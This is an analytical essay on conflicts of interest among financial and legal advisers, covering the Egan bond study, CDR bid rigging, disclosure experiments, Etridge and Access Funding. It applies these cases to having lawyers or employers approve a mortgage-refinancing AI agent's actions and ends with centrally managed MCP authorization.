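The clearest evidence from a real market comes from *Brokers vs. Retail Investors* (Egan, 2014), which compares pairs of bonds in which one was plainly worse. The bonds were reverse convertibles, which pay fixed interest but may repay the buyer in a company's shares if the share price falls far enough. On 30 June 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two one-year versions linked to Microsoft, with the same price and the same risk. One paid 11.25% interest and the other paid 9%, yet buyers put more than ten times as much money into the 9% bond. JPMorgan paid brokers 3.09% for selling the 9% bond and 2.15% for selling the 11.25% bond. On a $10,000 sale of the 9% bond, the broker earned $94 more, and the customer $225 less in interest, than on a sale of the better one.

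Egan found more than 100 bonds in such pairs among those issued between 2008 and 2012. When both versions were available, customers bought 16% more of the worse one. They would have earned about 1.6 percentage points more, on average, by buying the better one. The broker's fee was 1.12 percentage points higher on the worse bond. In the published version, *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (2019), Egan reports that the fee on the worse bond was typically about double the fee on the better one.

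This design comes close to showing that the fees caused the bad purchases. The two bonds in a pair were otherwise identical, so a hidden difference in quality can't explain why people chose the worse one. The issuer paid the broker's fee, so the broker had a reason to care about it but the customer didn't. However, banks didn't set the fees at random. A bank might have sold the worse bond mainly through brokers whose customers rarely compare prices, and some of those customers would have overpaid whatever the fee was.

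GAO's comparison of pension plans is much weaker evidence, though it covers more money. SEC staff examined 24 pension consultants in 2002 and 2003 and found that 13 had failed to disclose significant conflicts to their clients. GAO matched the consultants to 1,111 pension plans and compared the plans' returns from 2000 to 2004. Plans that used only consultants from the other 11 earned an average of about 4.5% a year, and plans that used only consultants from the 13 earned 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points less. For a plan of average size, with $155 million in assets, the difference is roughly $1.9 million to $2 million a year.

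GAO warned against treating this as proof that the conflicts caused the lower returns. The SEC hadn't chosen the consultants at random, and only 39 plans were in the comparison group, while 983 used consultants with serious disclosure failures. The other 89 plans used both kinds of consultant, and their returns showed no significant difference. GAO also grouped consultants by how well they disclosed conflicts, so some in the better group may have had conflicts too. A consultant who hides a conflict may also be careless or dishonest in other ways that lower returns.

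Estate agents sometimes sell their own homes, which allows another comparison. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price earns only $150 by holding out for an extra $10,000 on a client's home, so they may prefer a quick sale. On their own home, the agent keeps nearly all of the $10,000. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared nearly 100,000 home sales around Chicago, about 3,300 of them by agents who owned the home. The agents' homes sold for about 3.7% more than similar homes and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer.

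But agents might simply own nicer homes, in ways that Levitt and Syverson's property data could miss, such as the quality of a renovation. *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the question using the text of property listings to capture such details, and the premium dissipated. Agents do have an incentive to sell clients' homes quickly, but the 3.7% figure is poor evidence of how much that costs clients.

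Checking for conflicts also doesn't show that an adviser gives good advice. *Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) draws on 13 years of surveys of investment consultants, who recommend fund managers to pension plans and other large investors. Those surveyed had about 90% of the worldwide market. When a third of them began recommending a fund, it grew by about 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year. Yet the US share funds they recommended did no better than other US share funds. When every fund was counted equally, the recommended ones returned about 1 percentage point a year less, apparently because they were larger and large funds tended to do worse.

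Jenkinson and colleagues couldn't see individual consultants' recommendations or measure their conflicts of interest, so their study can't show whether pay affected the results. They suggest that pension trustees may hire consultants partly so they can defend their choice of fund if it does badly. A consultant hired for that reason helps the trustees avoid blame but may do nothing to prevent the loss. An AI agent's provider could be tempted to use a lawyer's approval in the same way.

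### CDR and the rigged auctions

When a town sells bonds to build a school, it receives the money at once but may spend it over several years. In the meantime, it can earn interest by placing the money with a bank under an investment agreement. Towns often hired a broker to invite bids and find the highest rate. Federal tax rules encouraged this by letting a town treat the winning rate as a fair market rate if the town received at least three genuine bids and no bidder could see the others' offers before bidding.

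CDR Financial Products, a firm in Beverly Hills, California, ran such auctions. Its founder and owner, David Rubin, took kickbacks from banks for running sham auctions, according to Courthouse News. CDR told a favoured bank what its rivals had bid and got other banks to submit bids intended to lose. The banks disguised some of the kickbacks as fees for unrelated swaps.

Suppose a town has $50 million to invest for two years. Bank A is willing to pay 4.2%. Bank B bids 3.9%, and bank C, which has agreed to lose, bids 3.5%. If bank A can't see the other bids, it might offer 4.2%. If the broker tells bank A about the 3.9% bid, bank A can offer 3.95% and still win. The town loses $125,000 a year, but its records show three bids and a contract with the highest bidder.

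ThinkAdvisor's *Former BofA Exec Sentenced Over Muni Bond Fraud* (2015) reports that Phillip Murphy, a manager at Bank of America, admitted taking part in fraud conspiracies with banks and brokers from 1998 to 2006, including one with CDR. Federal officials began investigating CDR in 2006 and charged the firm, Rubin and two colleagues in October 2009. These were the first charges in a wider investigation, which the Department of Justice's *Financial Products and Services Firm, Two Executives and One Former Executive Indicted* describes. Rubin and CDR pleaded guilty in December 2011, and the two colleagues did so later.

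The victims included Detroit and Jefferson County, Alabama. Both later went bankrupt, though their debts were far larger than the scheme could explain. PYMNTS's *Guilty Bid-Rigging Exec Resists Prison* reports that prosecutors identified 99 victims and asked for $11.5 million in restitution, and that banks paid $743 million to settle the wider investigation. Prosecutors recommended at least 19 years in prison for Rubin, but the judge gave him two years of probation, according to the New York Times' *Financial Adviser Sidesteps Prison in Bond-Rigging Case* (2014). The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Ex-CDR Chief Rubin Spared Prison in Muni Bid-Rigging Case* says he also had to do 500 hours of community service and pay up to $2.1 million in restitution, and that he and CDR owed $3.5 million in fines. Murphy went to prison for 26 months and CDR's former finance chief for 18 months.

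CDR had the expertise to run an honest auction, so a test of its knowledge wouldn't have exposed the fraud. The towns relied on CDR both to collect the bids and to vouch for them. They could have made cheating harder by having each bank send its sealed bid straight to the town, and by asking the banks to list every payment to CDR, including payments for other deals. An AI agent that collects loan offers is in a similar position. The homeowner's lawyer should get the final offers directly from the lenders, at least for a sample of transactions, and compare them with what the agent reported.

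### Does disclosing a conflict help?

CDR hid its payments, but disclosing them might not have solved the problem. The buyers in Egan's study could see the brokers' fees, because the SEC required issuers to publish them. In an extreme example from InvestmentNews' *Paging P.T. Barnum* (2010), Royal Bank of Scotland paid brokers 2.75% to sell a three-month note that could yield at most 2.56%, and the prospectus gave both figures. Policymakers still often assume that disclosure works. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it.

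Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. They randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They then sent a suggested value to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. An estimator could earn up to $5 for an accurate estimate. Some advisers earned money on the same basis. Others could earn up to $5.50 if the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some estimators about this incentive. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

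| | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Adviser rewarded for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser rewarded for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict of interest recommended values $3.32 above their own private estimates when the conflict was undisclosed, and $7.10 above them when the estimator knew about it. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to offset the scepticism they expect, and may feel less guilty about misleading somebody who has been warned. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more after a disclosure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

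The random assignment supports a causal claim about what disclosure did in this experiment, but it is less clear that disclosure would do the same damage elsewhere. The average estimate with disclosure was almost exactly right, because people tend to underestimate jars of coins and the inflated advice cancelled this out. Disclosure did harm by making individual estimates more scattered. A sensible estimator who distrusted the advice and guessed lower could easily end up further from the truth. The fall in estimators' earnings was also only borderline significant.

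A second experiment in Cain's dissertation addressed some of these problems by having 261 participants estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. They had detailed information about each house, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested about $255,000. Disclosure made estimators discount the advice by about $14,000 more, but the advice had gone up by about $19,000. Estimators earned $0.87 per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it, a statistically significant difference.

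Disclosure has worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. In later experiments, advisers who could choose how to earn their money were more likely to turn down a conflicted arrangement if they would have to disclose it. Advisers in the coin and house experiments could not choose. So a rule that makes a provider reveal its referral fees could help the homeowner by leading the provider to stop taking them, even if the homeowner never reads the disclosure.

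Cain expects disclosure to help people who know how far to discount the advice, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers, but not ordinary home buyers. If that is right, a lawyer who sees a hundred mortgages a year could make better use of the broker's fee disclosure than the homeowner could. Neither experiment tested this, because the estimators weren't experts.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that experiments disagree, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms may reduce the bad effects of disclosure. They argue that the favourable results often come from experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Real advisers often believe their own biased advice, which makes it much harder to discount. The unfavourable results may not fully apply to real advisers either, because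 students playing for a few dollars are unlike professionals who could lose a licence. The experiments are good evidence that disclosure can backfire, but not that it usually does.

### Would something else work better?

Concern for their reputation could keep advisers honest if clients found out who had misled them. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make advice worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But clients in their experiment eventually learned what the jars were worth, while a homeowner may refinance only a few times and never learn what the rejected loans would have cost.

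Advisers can also make their records look better than they are. Three large investment consultants claimed that the funds they recommended beat market benchmarks by an average of 1.73 percentage points a year. *Virtual Reality?* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used confidential records obtained by the UK's financial regulator to compare the same recommendations with similar funds, and found that they did 0.20 points worse. One consultant said that 88% of its recommended funds had beaten their benchmarks over five years. Across the three consultants, only about 52% had beaten the typical fund of their type. The consultants had left out some funds and included returns from before a fund joined the database. Before trusting a representative's record, a designer should ask for every past recommendation, including any the representative later withdrew.

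A public record of misconduct may not end an adviser's career. The Institute for the Fiduciary Standard (2016), which campaigns for stricter duties on advisers, summarises research showing that more than half of US brokers who disclosed a violation still had the same job the following year. Of those who left, 44% found another job in the industry within a year. Some of the violations may have been minor, but a client who assumes the market has already removed bad advisers is probably too optimistic.

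Legal liability gives advisers another reason to behave and can compensate the client, but only if someone discovers the problem and can prove it. GAO says establishing the harm to a single pension plan takes a detailed forensic audit, with at least five years of contracts, fees and payment records. That might be worthwhile for a pension plan with $155 million, but a homeowner who overpaid by $3,000 couldn't afford it. A duty to put the client first doesn't remove the temptation either. *The worst of both worlds* (Boyson, 2019) studied US firms that act as both brokers and investment advisers, and so owe this duty to their advisory clients. They still sold affiliated funds, took payments from fund companies and appeared to charge more than independent advisers. Boyson concludes that many may fall short of the duty. The study compares firms that differ in other ways, so it doesn't show what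 would happen without the duty.

Banning payments from the counterparty goes further, because it removes the incentive rather than leaving the client to adjust for it. Using a statistical model, Egan estimated that returns would rise by 0.8 percentage points if brokers' incentives matched their customers'. Customers would still have to spend time looking for a good bond, which Egan considers the bigger problem. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed the same market with and without such a ban.

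A partial ban can leave much of the conflict of interest in place. Since 2011, US rules have stopped mortgage brokers from earning more for a higher interest rate and from taking payment from both the borrower and the lender on the same loan. But one lender can still pay brokers more than another. A complete ban on payments from lenders could make advice harder to afford, since the homeowner would have to pay the broker directly. For a $240,000 mortgage, that seems a reasonable expense if it means the broker's pay doesn't depend on which lender makes the loan.

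A ban also doesn't deal with a success fee, which the homeowner pays only if the loan closes. A flat fee due whatever the broker recommends would fix this. An hourly fee is nearly as good, although it rewards slow work. If the homeowner can't avoid a success fee, someone other than the broker should advise on whether to refinance.

A second opinion can help with any of these conflicts. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. The second adviser must have no stake in the answer, which rules out a rival broker who hopes to win the homeowner's business by criticising the first. They should also form their own view before seeing the first recommendation, since people tend to stay close to a number they have heard, even one they know is unreliable. A homeowner could pay a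 lawyer a flat $500 to compare the lenders' original offers and say which one, if any, is worth taking. If the lawyer and the broker disagree, the homeowner should ask both to explain the difference in dollars before the AI agent signs anything.

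## Relying on a lawyer

A homeowner who pays a lawyer a flat fee to compare loan offers gets an adviser with no stake in which lender the homeowner chooses. Hiring a lawyer also gives the homeowner protections that many other representatives don't offer. Lawyers usually have to pass an exam to get a licence and can lose it for misconduct. They must keep a client's information confidential, with limited exceptions, so the homeowner can safely mention a likely divorce that would affect the choice of loan. They also owe the client a duty of loyalty, and a client can sue a lawyer who breaches it or gives careless advice.

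A licence doesn't show that a lawyer understands a particular loan, and a successful malpractice claim is worth little if the lawyer can't pay. Solicitors in England and Wales must carry insurance, but most US states don't require lawyers to have it. The homeowner should ask for proof of insurance and check that it covers advice about an AI agent's actions.

### Which decisions belong to the client

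The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states have adopted with variations. Under Rule 1.2, the client sets the objectives, and the lawyer must consult the client about how to pursue them. The homeowner's lawyer could decide how to ask a lender for a lower fee, but not how long the loan should run.

The client also decides whether to settle a dispute, but can authorise a settlement in advance. Suppose the homeowner claims that the old lender overcharged by $8,000, and tells the lawyer to accept any offer above $6,000. The lawyer can accept $6,500 without calling first. But if new records suggest that the overcharge was $30,000, the lawyer should ask again, because the circumstances have changed materially. The homeowner can also withdraw the authority at any time.

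Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to tell the client promptly about any decision that needs the client's informed consent and to explain enough for the client to decide. Informed consent means agreement after the lawyer has adequately explained the material risks and the reasonable alternatives.

Rule 1.7 covers conflicts of interest, such as a lawyer who represents both the homeowner and lender A. The lawyer can continue only if they reasonably believe they can represent both clients competently and each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. A lawyer who can't advise the homeowner to reject lender A's offer shouldn't take the job, even if the homeowner is willing to sign a waiver.

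Rule 1.8(f) covers payment by someone other than the client. If the AI agent's provider offers to pay the lawyer's $500 fee, the homeowner must give informed consent. The provider can't see confidential information without permission or interfere with the lawyer's judgement. So it could pay for the review but couldn't insist that the lawyer finish in ten minutes. Even with the homeowner's consent, the lawyer may be tempted to please the provider in the hope that it will send more clients.

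According to the ABA's comments on the rules, a client who has a separate lawyer's help in waiving a conflict of interest should generally count as having given informed consent. This comes close to treating the second lawyer's expertise as the client's, but the client still has to agree. A company's in-house lawyer can sign a waiver for the company, because a company can only act through people. If an individual's power of attorney let a lawyer waive that same lawyer's conflicts, it would defeat the purpose of Rule 1.7.

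### Why a general waiver can fail

Clients sometimes waive a lawyer's conflicts of interest before they arise. According to the ABA's comments, an open-ended waiver is usually ineffective, but it is more likely to be effective if the client often hires lawyers and understands the risk, especially if another lawyer advised the client and the waiver covers only unrelated matters.

*Sheppard Mullin v. J-M Manufacturing* (2018) shows the limits of this approach. In 2010, the law firm Sheppard Mullin agreed to defend J-M, a large plastic pipe maker, in a lawsuit brought on behalf of about 200 public bodies. One of them, a California utility district, was already the firm's client on employment matters. J-M's in-house lawyer had reviewed an agreement that let the firm represent other clients against J-M in unrelated matters, but the firm didn't tell J-M that the utility was its client. A court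 disqualified the firm in 2011, after it had worked about 10,000 hours on the case.

The California Supreme Court held that J-M had not given informed consent, because the firm knew about an existing conflict and didn't disclose it. This made the whole fee agreement unenforceable, though the firm could still seek some payment for the value of its work. The court didn't forbid advance waivers. J-M's experience could help it judge a conflict it knew about, but J-M couldn't learn from experience who the firm's other clients were. Similarly, a homeowner who accepts that a provider "may have relationships with lenders" hasn't agreed to a 1% referral fee that lender A already pays.

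The ABA applied similar reasoning to lawyers' own use of AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Some AI tools learn from what users enter, so one client's information could appear in an answer to someone else. The opinion advises lawyers to get informed consent before entering a client's information into such a tool, and says that boilerplate in an engagement letter isn't enough. The lawyer has to explain why they want to use the tool, what information it would receive, how others might use that information against the client, and how the client would benefit. A client who signs a general clause in an engagement letter can't know most of this.

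The opinion is advisory, and it doesn't require consent for every use of AI. For example, a lawyer can ask a tool a general question about prepayment penalties without mentioning the client. But a homeowner who hires a lawyer to check an AI agent's work should ask whether the lawyer will paste the loan contract into another AI system. The lawyer also has to check the tool's output, because a certificate that repeats the tool's mistakes doesn't protect the homeowner.

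### When a bank can rely on a solicitor's confirmation

English banks that lend to small businesses often want the owner's wife to guarantee the debt with her share of the family home. If her husband misled or pressured her into signing, she may later be able to have the guarantee cancelled. Banks protect themselves by having a solicitor explain the guarantee to her and confirm this in writing. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, set out when a bank can rely on this confirmation.

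The bank has to do four things:

- Write directly to the wife and ask her to choose a solicitor. The bank must explain that the solicitor's confirmation is meant to stop her from disputing the guarantee later, and must wait for her reply.
- Send the solicitor the financial details, including the purpose and terms of the new loan and the husband's existing debts. If the husband won't let the bank share them, the deal can't go ahead.
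- Tell the solicitor if it suspects that the husband has misled her or that she isn't acting freely.
- Get the solicitor's written confirmation.

The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and explain the documents in plain language. The solicitor must tell her that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, how much she could owe, and that the bank might increase the loan without asking her. They should discuss what other assets could repay the debt. The solicitor must also tell her that she has a choice, and ask whether she would rather negotiate, perhaps for a lower limit on her liability. The solicitor can't send the confirmation without her permission, and should refuse to send it if the bank withholds information.

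The wife still makes the decision. A solicitor who thinks the guarantee is unwise should tell her so and explain why, but can't veto it. But if someone is obviously and seriously wronging her, the solicitor should stop acting. The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to satisfy themselves that the wife was free from improper influence. The House of Lords rejected this as intrusive, expensive and unlikely to uncover the truth.

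More controversially, the solicitor can also act for the husband if there is no conflict of interest. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, accepted that a wife might speak less freely to her husband's solicitor, and that the solicitor might put her interests second. But a separate solicitor would cost more, and some wives would prefer someone they knew. He thought the solicitor's professional duty to the wife was normally enough protection. The SEC's staff take a similar view when they let a lawyer from the issuer's law firm represent a buyer. Both views place a lot of confidence in professional duty, even though experiments suggest that people often fail to discount biased advice enough.

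If the solicitor gives poor advice, the wife usually bears the loss and has to claim damages from the solicitor. The bank can still enforce the guarantee because the solicitor was acting for her, even if the bank asked for the advice. But the bank loses this protection if it knows that she didn't get proper advice, or knows facts that should have made it realise this. It also can't normally rely on a solicitor who wasn't acting for her. One of the wives, Mrs Wallace, won the right to a trial on that basis. Claims against solicitors can also fail, as happened in the one appeal where a wife had sued hers.

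*Etridge* also has a kind of sophistication exemption. A bank doesn't have to take these steps when the relationship between borrower and guarantor is commercial, because people in business can generally look after themselves. But a wife doesn't lose protection just because she is a director of her husband's company, since job titles don't reliably show who runs a business.

An AI agent's provider would be in the bank's position. It could send the homeowner's lawyer the agent's full log and the lenders' original offers, then wait for confirmation before the agent signed. This would work well for a waiver, because the lawyer would help the homeowner decide whether to accept a referral fee, but the homeowner would still give the consent. The homeowner would save less effort than with a representative who could decide alone.

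### When legal advice becomes a formality

The wives' lawyers told the court that everyone, including the banks, knew such advice was often "a charade". Lord Nicholls didn't go that far, but he found the poor quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. Such disputes were already common. A judge in an earlier case had counted at least eleven decisions in eight years, according to Auchmuty's *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) and other appeals*, an academic rewriting of the judgment from a feminist perspective.

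*Sexually Transmitted Debt* (1997), by the legal scholar Belinda Fehlberg, draws on interviews with about 20 people who had guaranteed a partner's debts, as well as with lawyers and lenders. Most of the guarantors were women. Many had received little or no legal advice, and what they did receive was often brief and came from a lawyer with ties to the husband or his business. Some signed because refusing seemed to threaten the marriage or the family's income. Fehlberg concluded that legal advice protected lenders more than guarantors.

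The sample was small and probably included too many people whose guarantees had gone wrong. The interviews also took place before *Etridge*, so they can't show whether its stricter steps improved the advice. But a clearer explanation wouldn't have helped someone who understood the risk and felt unable to refuse. The House of Lords acknowledged that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be under someone else's undue influence.

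### Access Funding and the lawyer on the phone

Access Funding, a company in Maryland, bought structured settlements, which pay compensation for an injury in instalments over many years. Many of the sellers were victims of lead poisoning with cognitive impairments, and the instalments were meant to support them long term. The Maryland Attorney General's *AG v Access Funding Complaint* describes sellers in Baltimore, aged 18 to 26, who had won their payments in lawsuits over lead paint.

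Between 2013 and 2015, Access Funding bought 163 settlements from 100 people, according to the legal blog post *class action settlement can't surrender state agency, CFPB's rights to recover* (2019). The sellers gave up $33.8 million in future payments, worth about $25.5 million at the time, for $7.7 million in cash. One seller, Crystal Linton, had been due $630,000 over 40 years, then worth more than $400,000, according to the ABA Journal's *State AG sues companies that bought structured settlements from lead-paint victims*.

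Some sellers may have badly needed cash, and even a fair buyer would have paid less than full value to cover its costs and make a profit. But a competent adviser could have shown the sellers how expensive this cash was. Suppose a settlement pays $1,000 a month for 20 years. At a 3% interest rate, those payments are worth about $180,000 today. Someone who sells them for 30% of their value gets about $54,000, which is like borrowing that amount at 22% a year.

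Maryland law was supposed to ensure that sellers got this kind of advice. A court had to approve each sale, and the seller first had to receive independent professional advice on its legal, tax and financial effects. The seller had to engage the adviser, and Justia's *2015 Maryland Code* (2015) shows that the adviser could not be affiliated with the buyer or take payment from it. The version in Justia's *2022 Maryland Statutes* (2022) also requires the court to find that the sale is in the seller's best interest and that its financial terms are fair.

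Almost all of Access Funding's Maryland sellers got their "independent" advice from one lawyer, Charles Smith. The complaint in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Access Funding, LLC* (2016) alleges that the company steered sellers to Smith and paid him $200 for each letter saying that he had advised them. It told him when to call and sent some sellers prepaid phones for the calls, which lasted a few minutes. Smith recited the contract's terms and asked whether the seller understood them, sometimes with the company's salespeople on the line. He had no information about the sellers' finances, and many of them had not yet spoken to him when they signed statements that they had received advice.

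Access Funding also made it harder for sellers to back out. The complaint describes advances that were often $500 for signing, $1,000 when the court set a date and another $1,000 when a judge approved the sale. A seller who withdrew would have to repay the money, so someone who had already spent $1,500 might have felt unable to withdraw even after good advice. The company sought approval for about 200 sales in Maryland, and the courts approved at least 158.

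The CFPB sued Access Funding, three executives and Smith in November 2016. The CFPB's *Access Funding, LLC; Access Holding, LLC; Reliance Funding, LLC; Lee Jundanian* describes how the court dismissed the claims about Smith's advice in 2017. The court accepted that he was the sellers' lawyer, and federal law generally stops the CFPB from regulating the practice of law. The legal relationship that was supposed to protect the sellers had therefore protected Smith from the regulator. The CFPB revived the claims by alleging that he had never really been their lawyer.

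In 2021 Smith agreed to repay $40,000, pay a $10,000 penalty and leave the structured-settlement industry permanently. Access Funding, its parent company and two of the executives together agreed to repay another $40,000 and pay a $10,000 penalty, and the third executive paid a $5,000 penalty in 2022. The two repayments came to less than 0.5% of the $17.8 million gap between what the settlements were worth and what the sellers received. The company and the executives also had to stop referring sellers to any particular adviser. The CFPB scheduled payments to victims from March 2025 to August 2026, about a decade after the sales.

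A private class action could have left the sellers worse off. Its proposed settlement would have paid them only 4% of their losses and ended the state and federal claims too, according to the Public Justice Center's *Court of Appeals ruling upholds Consumer Protection Division’s authority* (2020). The centre had filed briefs supporting the state. Two Maryland appeals courts ruled that the private parties couldn't settle the state's claims.

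The criminal case revealed that Smith was the best friend of Raffi Boghosian, the company's chief operating officer, and secretly received kickbacks when sales went through, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Former Access Funding Chief Operating Officer and Two Lawyers Convicted of Theft* (2022). The money came through Anuj Sud, the lawyer who filed the company's court petitions. A Baltimore court convicted all three men of theft and conspiracy in a case covering 94 sellers, some of whom had received as little as 8 cents for each dollar of value.

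The Supreme Court of Maryland ordered the interim suspension of a lawyer named Charles Edward Smith in *Attorney Grievance v. Smith* (January 2023). He appears to be the same man, although the order doesn't mention Access Funding. If so, he kept his licence for more than seven years after the sales ended.

We can't infer from one fraud how often lawyers sell their approval, and most lawyers would presumably have refused this work. But Smith had a licence and professional duties, and judges relied on his letters when they approved sales. They could have discovered the problem by asking how he was paid, how many of the company's other customers he had advised, and what he knew about this seller's finances. A lawyer's certificate should include this information by default.

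### What a lawyer's certificate should say

For an AI agent's action, the lawyer could prepare a short certificate for the provider and the counterparty, and a fuller letter for the client. This table gives an example for the refinancing.

| Item | What the lawyer writes | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent may sign lender B's contract dated 3 March for $240,000 over 20 years at a fixed 6%. This certificate lapses if any term changes. | Everyone |
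| Who decided | The homeowner chose this loan after a private meeting with the lawyer on 4 March. | Everyone |
| Ties and payment | The homeowner chose the lawyer and pays $500 whether or not the loan closes. The lawyer has done no work for the provider or any of the lenders in the past two years. | Everyone |
| Evidence | The lawyer read the full contract and got all three offers directly from the lenders. The lawyer did not look for cheaper lenders. With the homeowner's consent, an AI tool listed the fees, and the lawyer checked the list against the contract. | Everyone |
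| Consequences | The monthly payment falls from $1,861 to $1,719. Repaying within two years costs up to $4,800. Lenders A and C still have copies of the bank records. | Client |
| Advice | The lawyer's recommendation, and the reasons for and against a 30-year loan or keeping the old one. | Client |

The "who decided" entry matters because a client may decide with a lawyer's help, or the lawyer may decide alone under a mandate. In the example, the homeowner decided, so the certificate can support a waiver as well as acceptance of the loan. If the lawyer approves the loan alone under a mandate, the certificate should identify the clause that allowed it, and the provider should ask the homeowner separately about any conflict of interest that needs a waiver.

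The client's letter is separate because the lawyer's advice is confidential. In *Etridge*, the bank learned that the solicitor had advised the wife but had no right to know what the solicitor had told her. A lender that could read the homeowner's letter might learn that the lawyer thought the fee was too high but that the homeowner was desperate to close.

The lawyer should certify only the proposed action and the documents they have examined. They can't promise that the AI agent will behave well later, and few lawyers could competently test its software. The provider should check that the contract the agent is about to sign matches the one the lawyer read, and stop the agent if it doesn't.

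### When a lawyer costs too much

A lawyer's review is worth paying for if it saves more on average than it costs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI agent has chosen a mortgage that would cost the homeowner an extra $15,000, and a lawyer would catch the mistake four times in five. The review then saves $600 on average, which is more than the $500 fee. A designer can roughly estimate these probabilities by planting errors and studying past deals.

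By the same calculation, a lawyer's review would cost more than it saves for most everyday actions. At $300 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $75. Even if an AI agent had a one-in-five chance of triggering a $200 restaurant cancellation fee, a lawyer who caught every mistake would save only $40 on average. At that rate, reviewing each of the 720 coding actions that would have interrupted users in OpenAI's snapshot would cost $54,000. Waiting for a lawyer could also be expensive if a loan offer expires in the meantime.

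Cost didn't excuse the poor advice that sellers got at Access Funding. The average settlement was worth about $156,000 and sold for about $47,000, so sellers could have gained far more from a $1,000 review than it cost. But many probably couldn't have paid $1,000 up front, and if the fee had come out of the proceeds, the lawyer would have been paid only if the sale went ahead. Legal aid would avoid both problems, and so would a fee that the buyer pays into a neutral fund whether or not the sale goes ahead, as long as the buyer doesn't choose the lawyer.

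If an AI agent acts often, the user could pay a lawyer once to review its mandate, and again only before the agent does something expensive or hard to undo. The mandate could let the agent book any restaurant with free cancellation and require it to ask the user about any other booking.

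## Relying on an institution that buys for others

A lawyer who spends ten hours reviewing the contract for an AI agent might charge $3,000, which is more than most individual users would pay. An employer with 2,000 staff could buy the same review for $1.50 a person. Schools, hospitals and unions can also spread the cost of expertise in this way. But an institution has its own budget and its own relationship with the provider, so its interests can differ from those of the people it buys for.

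### Who bears the result

Suppose the homeowner's employer offers the refinancing agent to all its staff as a benefit. The employer pays the provider $20 a month for each person, so it consents to that price for itself and only needs to understand the deal. If it also agrees that the provider may take referral fees from lenders, it consents as the staff's representative, because they may end up with more expensive loans. For that, it must understand the deal, have authority from the staff, and be independent of the provider.

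Suppose the provider cuts the price to $15 if the employer accepts the referral fees. The employer saves $120,000 a year. If 50 employees refinance that year and each pays an extra $3,000 over the life of the loan, they lose $150,000 in total. A purchasing manager could understand every clause and still take the discount.

A single approval can also cover both kinds of consent. An employer that connects an AI agent to staff mailboxes gives it both the company's sales figures, which are the company's to share, and an employee's message to the personnel department about an illness.

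### How an administrator replaces the consent screen

Institutions already consent for their staff in this way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. In 2026 the project behind it finished an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which replaces separate consent prompts for each service with a single login, according to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026). Anthropic offers it in a test version to business customers of its AI system Claude. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* and its developer documentation describe the process:

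1. An administrator picks a service, such as the project-management tool Asana, and links it to the company's identity provider, which is the system that handles staff logins.
2. The administrator chooses which staff roles get the connection and which permissions Claude can request, then turns it on.
3. An employee logs in to Claude with their work account. Claude gets a signed statement from the identity provider that confirms who the employee is, and sends it to the service's authorisation server.
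4. The server checks the signature, who issued the statement, whom it is for and whether it has expired. It then gives Claude a digital key to the service.
5. When the key expires, Claude gets a new one without involving the employee.

The employee sees no consent page, and the connection is already there when they open Claude. Previously, the administrator enabled a service and each employee then authorised it personally. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* quotes an engineer whose company connected 2,000 employees with "zero extra steps".

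There are good reasons for central control. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project points out that individual consent left security teams with no consistent policy or central record, and that employees could link personal accounts to work tools by mistake. Central control also makes it easier to end access. When someone leaves the company, the administrator removes them from the identity provider, and their access ends once any existing keys expire or someone revokes them. Posta, Pathan and Kobler, who work for companies that sell this kind of software, argue in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth* that "asking each user to consent is the wrong model" for a business. They are right about the sales figures, but the message about an illness is a harder case. The MCP project itself accepts that individual authorisation may suit consumers who decide what happens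 to their own data.

Microsoft has a similar system for ordinary apps. Its consent prompt lists the permissions an app requests, shows whether the publisher has verified its identity, and links to a form for reporting suspicious apps. Once an administrator consents for the whole organisation, employees don't see the prompt unless the app requests new permissions. Microsoft warns administrators that organisation-wide consent can give a publisher access to every mailbox, and tells them not to approve an app if they aren't sure who controls it.

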